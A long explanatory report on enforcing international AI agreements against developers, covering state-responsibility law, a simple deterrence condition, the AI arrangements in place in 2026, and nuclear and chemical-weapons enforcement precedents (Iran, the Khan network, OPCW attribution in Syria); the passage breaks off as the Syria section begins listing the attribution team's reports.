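# How international bodies can enforce AI agreements against developers that break them

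## What it takes to enforce an agreement against an AI developer

An international AI agreement is a set of rules that several governments accept about how people may build or use AI systems. Enforcing one requires finding out that a rule has been broken, identifying who broke it, and stopping or penalising them. As of December 2026, no binding treaty in force limits how companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Researchers have drafted such treaties, and governments have set up a few weaker arrangements. Most practical experience with enforcement comes from neighbouring fields such as arms control, export controls and European market regulation.

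Enforcement involves a multi-state body, its member states and an AI developer. A multi-state body is an organisation or coalition of states that can take decisions about compliance, such as the European Union or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its member states supply its money, much of its intelligence and usually all of its police power. The developer is the company or other organisation that trains an AI model or has it trained. The two states that matter especially to a developer are its home state, whose law governs it (usually the place of incorporation), and its host state, where its computers are located.

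A training run is the full process of adjusting a model's internal numbers against very large amounts of data until the model performs well. Large runs take place in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips with their power supply and cooling. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about twelve days.

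Most proposed agreements base their rules on the amount of computation used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Computing power appeals to enforcers because it is physical and comes from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can see and count it. But the link between computation and danger is an observed pattern that changes as algorithms improve, and experts disagree about whether to count computation used after the main training phase. A developer close to the threshold could therefore dispute even a rule that consists of a single number.

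### The four steps

Detection means obtaining evidence that someone has probably broken a rule. The evidence can come from inspectors, the developer's own reports, whistleblowers, or satellites and intercepted signals, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. It may show that something happened without showing who was responsible. For example, a satellite image of a data centre drawing unusual amounts of power does not identify the customer who rented the chips.

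Attribution identifies who is responsible for a violation, and it has two parts that people often confuse. Technical attribution establishes which organisation, system or person carried out the act. Legal attribution establishes whether international law treats the act as the act of a state. Investigators can identify beyond doubt the employee who carried out the act and still have no state to hold responsible. Attribution also needs a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be before the enforcement body may declare a violation. A low standard will sometimes lead the body to accuse innocent companies, while a very high one lets a developer protect itself merely by keeping poor records.

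An enforcement body should set limits on the target, scale and duration of its response in advance, and state the conditions for ending it. Bodies often arrange their options as a response ladder, from a request for clarification to coercion.

The last step, dividing cost and risk among the members, is easy to leave out of a treaty text because it concerns their dealings with each other and not with the violator. Members have to pay for inspectors, their exporters lose sales when the body imposes sanctions, and they may face retaliation. If one member expects to carry most of this burden, it has a reason to doubt the evidence of a violation, and the body may never respond.

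### Reaching a company through states

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A company cannot ratify one and, as a rule, owes nothing under it directly.

Suppose a developer is incorporated in state A, rents a data centre in state B and sells its model to customers in states C and D. The four states have agreed on a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and the developer exceeds it. State A can order the company to stop and prosecute its directors. State B can inspect the data centre or cut off its electricity. States C and D can fine the company over its sales there or close their markets to it. An international body can do these things only if its members have given it the power, as the European Union's members have done in the areas it governs. Otherwise it can only report its findings to the four governments and ask them to act.

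In some respects, an agreement is easier to enforce against a company than against a state. A company has no army, and ordinary courts can reach its bank accounts and customers. But it can also move its next training run to another host state or work through a subsidiary, and it can go bankrupt, which limits how much anyone can recover from it. Its home government may also side with it, because the company matters to the economy or because the government uses the model itself. The members are then in a dispute with the home state, and they need to know whether that state has done anything unlawful.

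### When a company's act becomes a state's responsibility

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on this question in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, adopted in August 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their consistent practice. A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Private conduct is not attributable to a state unless one of a few exceptions applies.

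Article 4 covers state organs, whatever their function. A model that a defence ministry trains in its own laboratory is the state's model. Article 5 adds other entities that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are acting in that capacity. A private firm that runs a prison is a typical case. An AI company selling a chatbot exercises no governmental authority. If a government delegated decisions on visa applications to the company, Article 5 might cover that work, but not its other business.

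Article 8 is the most likely route for attributing an AI company's conduct to a state. It covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry out the conduct at issue. Lawyers have argued mostly about the word "control". In 1986 the International Court of Justice, deciding Nicaragua's case against the United States, held that American money, training and weapons did not make the contra rebels' abuses American acts, because that would have required effective control of the particular operations. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups in 1999, but the International Court of Justice declined to follow it in 2007. The commission's commentary, printed in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, starts from the position that even a state-owned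 company is separate from the state. A government order to carry out a forbidden training run would therefore make the run an act of state A, but subsidies, government contracts or a shareholding probably would not.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the court treated the continued occupation as an act of Iran because Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. The court did not treat the initial seizure as an act of Iran. A government that discovered a secret training run, publicly defended it and took the model for its own use would similarly risk being held responsible for the run. Expressing general sympathy for the company would not be enough to make the government responsible.

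In many cases none of these articles will apply, and the violation will remain a private act. State A may still be responsible for its own failure to take reasonable care over the company, which lawyers call a breach of due diligence. In the Tehran case, for example, Iran was responsible from the first day for failing to protect the embassy, whoever had attacked it. The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so if state A had a sensible law, inspected the company and acted on warnings, it would not be in breach merely because the company had deceived it.

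The 2001 articles set out the consequences of a breach but leave it to treaties and custom to create duties such as this one. An AI treaty therefore has to state the obligation explicitly, for example that each party shall prevent training runs above the threshold on its territory and by companies incorporated there. The treaty could go further, since Article 55 allows special rules to displace the general ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes its parties responsible for national activities in space even when non-governmental entities carry them out. A similar clause in an AI treaty would make state A responsible for its developer's breach without anyone having to show that the state controlled the developer. It would also give state A a strong reason to monitor the developer closely, though it might discourage the state from signing.

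### Why countermeasures can target only a state

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation towards another state, but which the law excuses because the other state broke its obligation first. Suspending part of a trade treaty is a common example. Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrongful act, and only to bring that state back into compliance, not to punish it. The articles that follow exclude the use of force and require the measure to be commensurate with the injury. The injured state must also demand compliance and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must end once the other state complies.

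A developer cannot be the target of a countermeasure, because it is not a state. States C and D can still fine the company for its sales on their markets or refuse it an export licence, since these are ordinary uses of domestic law. They need to justify a measure as a countermeasure only when it would break a promise to state A, such as a commitment to open trade in computing services. They then have to show that state A itself breached an obligation, which again raises the questions of whether it controlled the developer or took reasonable care. The commission acknowledges in its commentary that firms may lose business, or even go bankrupt, when a state suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure.

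A body with many members faces a further difficulty, because Article 49 gives the right to take countermeasures to an injured state, and a forbidden training run may not have injured anyone yet. Article 54 leaves open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures on behalf of a group. A treaty that listed its own responses and named who may use them would avoid this dispute.

### A simple deterrence condition

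The four steps combine in a way that a small piece of arithmetic makes visible. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and no one has measured these quantities for AI developers. Let d be the chance that the body detects a violation, a the chance that it attributes the violation once detected, and r the chance that the members respond once they know who did it. Let L be the loss that the response imposes and G the gain that the violator keeps. A violator who weighs only expected gains and losses is deterred when

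d × a × r × L > G

If d = 0.6, a = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the product of the three chances is 0.21. The loss then has to exceed G/0.21, or about 4.8 times the gain, even though each chance is at least one half.

Because the chances are multiplied, the same increase reduces the required loss most when it is made to the lowest one, which here is r. Raising r by 0.3, to 0.8, lowers the required loss to about 3.0 times the gain. The same increase in d lowers it to about 3.2 times, and in a, which would then be certain, to about 3.3 times. Disagreement among members over who will bear the costs of retaliation lowers r. If r falls to 0.1 while d and a stay the same, the loss has to be nearly 24 times the gain.

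A company cannot lose more than it has, so even the largest possible fine may not meet the condition if its managers believe that a forbidden model would give them a dominant position in the world economy. Removing the gain, for instance by forcing the developer to delete the model, then works better than a larger penalty because it lowers G. The condition also assumes that the managers estimate the chances correctly. If they think detection is impossible, they will go ahead whatever the true value of d.

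### What exists in late 2026

Three arrangements come closest to an international agreement on AI, and none of them gives anyone a means of penalising a developer.

The most formal agreement is the framework convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). By late October 2026, the treaty's list of parties showed that twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, had signed it, as had the European Union. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

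The Council of Europe's AI convention would not change much for a frontier developer if it entered into force. Its duties fall on the parties, which must address the risks from private actors but may choose how (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exclusion would cover many training runs. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. Parties can choose to cover more of that activity. Norway and the European Union have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to private actors, the Union through its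 own AI Act, and any fine would then come from the Act. The convention's Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, issues findings and recommendations, and Portfolio describes it as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The US government is the only government behind it. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies voluntarily agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that reviews the results. The Accord carries no penalties,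 and PYMNTS pointed out that companies do not have to publish their audits.

A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, objected to the Accord's wording. It says the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the former official argued that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has violated them. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also face legal pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection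 and competition agency, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that falsely advertised its compliance with the Accord might conceivably break the same law, but that would be a domestic American case.

The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have agreed only to talk. At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also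 said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The September statements set no limit on what a developer in either country may train. The incident channel could still help with detection if a government were willing to use it to report on one of its own companies.

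## Nuclear enforcement against Iran and against the Khan supply network

None of these three arrangements gives anyone the right to inspect a developer. The IAEA has inspected nuclear facilities for decades, and two connected cases show how nuclear enforcement has fared against a state, Iran, and against private suppliers. The suppliers belonged to a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, which sold nuclear equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

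Both cases center on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs need about 90%. Plants usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, and each plant needs thousands of them. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

### How safeguards work

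States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The state declares its material and facilities and reports every change. Inspectors then check the books against what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

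A plant that starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The cause may be theft, residue in the pipes or measurement error, and measurement error grows with the amount of material the plant handles. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, although the IAEA's working assumption is that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb.

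Inspectors seal containers and install cameras in halls to tell whether anyone has moved nuclear material between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the particles, which can reveal enrichment years after it took place.

Accounting covers only what the state has declared. To find undeclared sites, the IAEA uses satellite images, wider access rights under an Additional Protocol that many states have accepted, and intelligence from its members. American satellite images helped persuade its Board to demand a special inspection in North Korea in 1993. But members choose which intelligence to share, and that intelligence can be false. In March 2003 the agency's head told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged.

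The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology and the agency's members elect the other 22. The Board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state.

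### From the 2002 disclosure to the 2015 deal

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed two undeclared sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The main steps since then, with the time between them, are these:

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2002 | Exiles reveal Natanz and Arak | |
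| 24 September 2005 | Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 3 years 1 month |
| 4 February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 4 months |
| 23 December 2006 | Resolution 1737 imposes sanctions | 10½ months |
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and six powers agree the nuclear deal | 8 years 7 months |
| 12 June 2025 | Board finds non-compliance again | 9 years 11 months |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel begins bombing nuclear sites | 1 day |
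| 28 August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany start snapback | 11 weeks |
| 27 September 2025 | UN sanctions return | 30 days |
| 9 September 2026 | Board reports the 2025 finding to the Security Council | 11½ months |

Iran probably did not breach its safeguards agreement by building Natanz in secret. The agreement then required Iran to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and none had yet arrived at Natanz. Inspectors did find other breaches, including Iran's failure to report uranium it had received from China in 1991. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a plant when it decides to build it, but Iran later stopped applying the rule. An AI treaty whose duties began only with a training run would similarly let developers build data centres without reporting them.

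The IAEA's head reported Iran's failures to the Board in November 2003. The Board took almost two more years to call them non-compliance, largely because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a halt to enrichment. Even then it put off reporting them to the Security Council. The IAEA Board's resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), committed it only to "address the timing and content" of that report later. The resolution passed 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, and Britain's foreign secretary said Iran was getting another chance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*.

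In Resolution 1737, the Security Council banned the supply of enrichment technology to Iran and ordered every state to freeze the assets of ten organisations and twelve people. Several of the ten were companies, including one that had acted as a front for the Natanz project. The Council did not have to show that a listed company was an organ of the Iranian state, because it was using its own powers under the UN Charter and not taking countermeasures. Each government then had to apply the freeze to banks and traders under its own law. Later resolutions added to the list and the nuclear deal removed some names, with 23 people and 61 organisations remaining in 2018 (United Nations, 2018).

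Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept to the limits at first but complied less as the American sanctions intensified.

### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

The Board's second finding concerned Iran's past nuclear activities. Inspectors had detected man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a nuclear programme that ended in the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from that programme at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018 and then moved it. Nobody outside Iran knows where it went. The Board set out this evidence in its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic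 Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), which passed by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions.

The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate, which left the agency unable to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to a bomb. It did not claim that Iran had diverted material or was building a bomb. This standard puts the burden of proof on the inspected party. If it applied to AI developers, missing records of a training run could themselves be a violation, so a developer would not benefit from losing them.

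Israel attacked the next day, bombing Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. Neither the Board nor the Security Council had authorised the strikes. The agency stopped its verification work when the strikes began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month, according to the text of a later IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

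The bombing badly damaged inspectors' ability to detect violations in Iran. Before the attacks, they had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as potentially enough for a bomb, which gives the often-quoted figure of ten weapons. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the enriched uranium is still at one site, The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported, but it has not been able to check.

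Iran accuses the two attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. The strikes followed the Board's finding, but this does not prove the charge, because the Board had years of independent grounds for its finding. The timing does give other governments a reason to fear that an adverse finding will lead to an attack, and therefore less reason to let inspectors in.

### How snapback got round the veto

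An ordinary sanctions resolution needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Western governments negotiating the 2015 deal expected that Russia or China might one day veto the return of sanctions. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the United Nations, therefore required the Council to vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted, instead of whether to restore them.

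Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". If the Council did not then pass a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief, the old sanctions returned automatically. A veto of that resolution would bring the sanctions back, so Russia could not use its veto to protect the relief, and any permanent member that wanted sanctions could block the relief alone. Galbraith (2021) calls such a clause a "trigger termination", because it lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a Council resolution.

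Britain, France and Germany gave notice under the snapback clause on 28 August 2025. They had little time left, since the clause would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, with nine against and two abstaining. A last attempt to extend it failed by the same margin a week later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

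The clause left room for argument about who could use it. The United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that leaving had not affected its rights under the resolution. Most of the Council disagreed. In 2025 the European governments were still in the deal, but Russia and China claimed that the Europeans had forfeited the right through their own violations. Russia and China still treat the sanctions as void, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

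Snapback allowed UN sanctions on Iran to be restored without a veto, but permanent members of the Security Council can still veto measures needed to apply them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a new mandate for the expert panel that investigates sanctions breaches. The committee that oversees the sanctions has had no chair all year and cannot work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). A treaty with an automatic penalty would also need automatic rules for staffing and paying the people who monitor it.

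### Iran since the return of sanctions

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board put off reporting its June 2025 finding at its meetings in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, hoping that Iran would cooperate. Iran agreed on inspection procedures with the agency in Cairo in September 2025 but cancelled the agreement in November after the Board passed another critical resolution.

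By the summer of 2026 Iran was allowing no inspections. France, Germany, Britain and the United States asked the IAEA's Board to report Iran to the UN Security Council, in a statement the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said the agency's staff had done their job and it was time for the Board to do the same. The Board agreed on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. New Council measures are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

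The United States and Israel started a second war on 28 February 2026, and it has overtaken the legal process. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have had no access to other facilities. In November the IAEA again reported that it could not rule out diversion. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the agency cannot demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The Board answers that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

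By early December the American navy was blockading Iran's ports, and President Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reported that Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil from the Persian Gulf, until the blockade ended. The dispute therefore also hurts countries that buy or sell Gulf oil, most of which had no say in the decision to attack.

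### How investigators found the Khan network

Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of the firms that made the parts, and he used both to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From 1987 he and his partners also sold the technology abroad, first to Iran.

The network spread its work over several countries. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled orders and payments, and a factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge parts. German and Swiss engineers supplied expertise, Turkish firms supplied electronics, and a South African workshop built the pipework that feeds uranium gas into the machines. None of these workshops needed uranium, so the IAEA's accounting had nothing to measure there. The Malaysian company said it thought the parts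 were for the oil and gas industry.

American and British intelligence agencies uncovered the trade. They had followed Khan for years and had at least one source inside the network, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who oversaw production in Malaysia and later said he had worked with the CIA. In October 2003 they tracked a cargo of centrifuge parts from Malaysia through Dubai to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The owner sent the ship to Taranto in Italy at the German government's request, so no navy had to board it by force. Officials there removed five containers.

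Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March 2003. It renounced its weapons programmes on 19 December and gave inspectors equipment and documents that exposed the suppliers. The search in Taranto had missed a container of Turkish parts, which arrived in Libya the following March.

The discoveries also helped the IAEA investigate Iran. Inspectors there had found traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had come in on second-hand equipment. Pakistan let the agency examine Pakistani centrifuge parts for comparison. In 2005 the IAEA concluded that the results broadly supported Iran's explanation for most of the traces. The results also strengthened the evidence of where Iran's equipment had come from.

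### What Pakistan knew, and who went to prison

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said his government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years and never allowed the IAEA or any foreign government to question him in person. Khan later withdrew his confession and claimed the army had known about a shipment to North Korea.

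There are reasons to believe him. Khan ran a state laboratory under military guard, and some of the cargo for North Korea reportedly travelled on military aircraft. But he had unusual freedom to spend money and travel without supervision, which he could have used for private business. American officials said they had no evidence that Pakistan's leaders had approved the sales. They also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, so they had little reason to press for more evidence. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what the head of its laboratory does in his official capacity, even against orders, but not for a private business he runs on the side. Proving that Khan had acted in his official capacity would have required witnesses and records that Pakistan controlled.

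Even proof might not have been enough, because Pakistan has never joined the NPT and so had not accepted the treaty's ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

The treatment of the other members depended mostly on where they lived. Malaysia held Tahir without trial for four years and released him in 2008. Its police accepted that the factory's owners had not known what the parts were for. A South African court gave Gerhard Wisser, who had arranged the pipework, an 18-year suspended sentence. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years after an earlier trial collapsed. In 2012, a Swiss court sentenced Urs Tinner to 50 months, which he had already served while awaiting trial.

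The Swiss case also shows how intelligence work can hinder a prosecution. The Swiss government had ordered many of the files destroyed, including designs for nuclear weapons, and had refused to let prosecutors pursue the Tinner family's dealings with the CIA. A body that relies on informants inside a company will sometimes have to choose between protecting its sources and convicting the people involved.

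### Resolution 1540 and private suppliers

Some of Khan's suppliers lived in countries whose export laws were weak or did not cover what they did. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which President George W. Bush had called for in September 2003, before the *BBC China* seizure. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws against anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" who makes, acquires, transports or transfers nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for it and passed an export control act in September 2004. Malaysia passed one in 2010.

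The Council imposed these duties on all states, including those outside the NPT. Several governments objected that fifteen states were legislating for the rest. The resolution also lets each state decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective", and the committee that reviews their reports cannot punish anyone. A similar resolution on AI could require every country to make forbidden training runs a crime without waiting for a treaty, but the United States or China could veto it.

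### Who was detected, blamed and made to pay

In both cases the decisive tip came from outside the inspection system. The IAEA could then gather evidence in Iran for two decades because a treaty gave it the right to be there, but it had no such right in the Malaysian factory or in Khan's laboratory. Investigators of the network depended on a shipowner's cooperation, Libya's change of policy and the police of half a dozen countries.

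Blame was easier to assign in Iran's case because the state had signed the agreement and owned the sites. In the Khan case, blame fell on individuals, and Pakistan, which had employed Khan, escaped formal responsibility. Sanctions for Iran's violations hurt its whole economy, while the network's members lost at most a few years of freedom. Libya, the network's best-known customer besides Iran, gained diplomatic recognition by giving up what it had bought.

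An AI developer would be private, like the Khan network, but would have a large fixed site, like Iran. An international body would have the most trouble enforcing an agreement if the developer's home state acted as Pakistan did when it punished Khan lightly and kept foreign investigators away from him.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Supporters of an IAEA for AI can point out that uranium also has lawful uses. Safeguards were designed for a civilian industry, which can operate as long as it accounts for its nuclear material. Large AI training runs, like enrichment, depend on equipment from few suppliers. Wasil and colleagues conclude from five arms-control and export agreements that verification is essential. Their main warning is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and under which the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.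 They also note that the United States rejected a verification scheme for that convention partly to protect commercial secrets. AI companies would surely raise the same objection.

The first objection to the comparison concerns the accounting equation, which works because uranium cannot be in two places at once. Inspectors can apply it to chips, which have serial numbers, but a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model, so counting chips does not reveal what they have computed. The equation fails altogether for a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, because copying them leaves nothing missing from the stock. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive.

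Physics also fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and the figure of 25 kg has been used for decades. A limit on training computation has no such fixed basis, and each revision would have to be negotiated anew. The Board took more than three years to reach a finding after the Natanz disclosure, while a large training run could be over in weeks.

The Khan network may be a better guide to AI than Iran's uranium program, because its goods were machine parts with ordinary uses, its members were companies and engineers, and its most valuable product was information. The Swiss destroyed the Tinners' weapon designs but could not be sure that no one else had a copy. Anyone with a copy still needed a plant and many kilograms of enriched uranium to build a weapon, whereas someone with a stolen AI model needs only enough computers to run it, usually far fewer than it took to train.

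## How an international body named the users of chemical weapons in Syria

Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria named the air force brigade responsible, even though the government denied using chemical weapons and kept investigators away from the places where gas had killed people. Investigators of the Khan network, by contrast, never established what Pakistan's government had known. The Syria investigators worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans these weapons outright. All 193 member states sit in the OPCW's Conference, 41 of them sit on its Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. A member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of another, though none ever has.

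Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2013 under American and Russian pressure, after a suspected attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. This averted threatened Western strikes, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). By January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapon that Syria had declared, but gas attacks had continued.

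### Finding that gas was used and naming who used it

In 2014 the OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used in particular attacks. Investigators can show this with samples that contain the chemical, patients with matching symptoms and witnesses whose accounts agree. To name the user, they also have to show how the chemical arrived and who controlled the aircraft or gun that delivered it. Arab News' *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds* explained that the mission had no authority to name the user.

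Member states had several reasons for not letting the mission name those responsible. The mission needed the Syrian government's consent to enter the country, and it could report that chlorine had been used without accusing anyone. Naming a government comes close to declaring that it has broken the treaty, a decision that states had reserved for themselves in the Conference, the Executive Council and the UN Security Council. Russia, Syria's ally, had a veto in the Security Council and wanted such decisions to stay there.

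The restriction sometimes produced odd results. In March 2019 the mission reported that chlorine cylinders dropped from the air had hit the town of Douma. It did not say who had dropped them, although Al-Bab (2019) pointed out that the rebels had no aircraft.

### The joint investigation and Russia's veto

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a separate body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to name those responsible. It attributed four attacks to Syrian government forces and two to the Islamic State group (ISIL). In October 2017 it said it was "confident" that Syria had released sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April, killing about 100 people.

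The Council had given the mechanism only a temporary mandate. Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, according to The Trench, a website on disarmament. The mandate had nothing like the snapback clause on Iran, so the veto ended the investigation.

*OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) describes how Britain and 11 other countries then asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. Britain had its own reason to act, because someone had poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. The Conference had to vote even on the agenda. On 27 June it adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

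The proposal needed two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes. It received 82 of 106 votes, or 77%. If abstentions had counted, it would have received 62% and failed.

The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. This applied only to attacks in which the fact-finders had determined that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the joint mechanism had not reported. Any other member investigating an attack on its own territory could ask the OPCW for help identifying the perpetrators. In November 2018 the members also agreed to fund the work. In *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, Sanders-Zakre (2018) called that agreement a notable gain.

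### The attribution team and its standard of proof

The Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. It had 33 eligible attacks and chose nine to concentrate on, judging them by the number of casualties, the quality of the existing evidence and the chemical involved. Its first four reports covered six of the nine:

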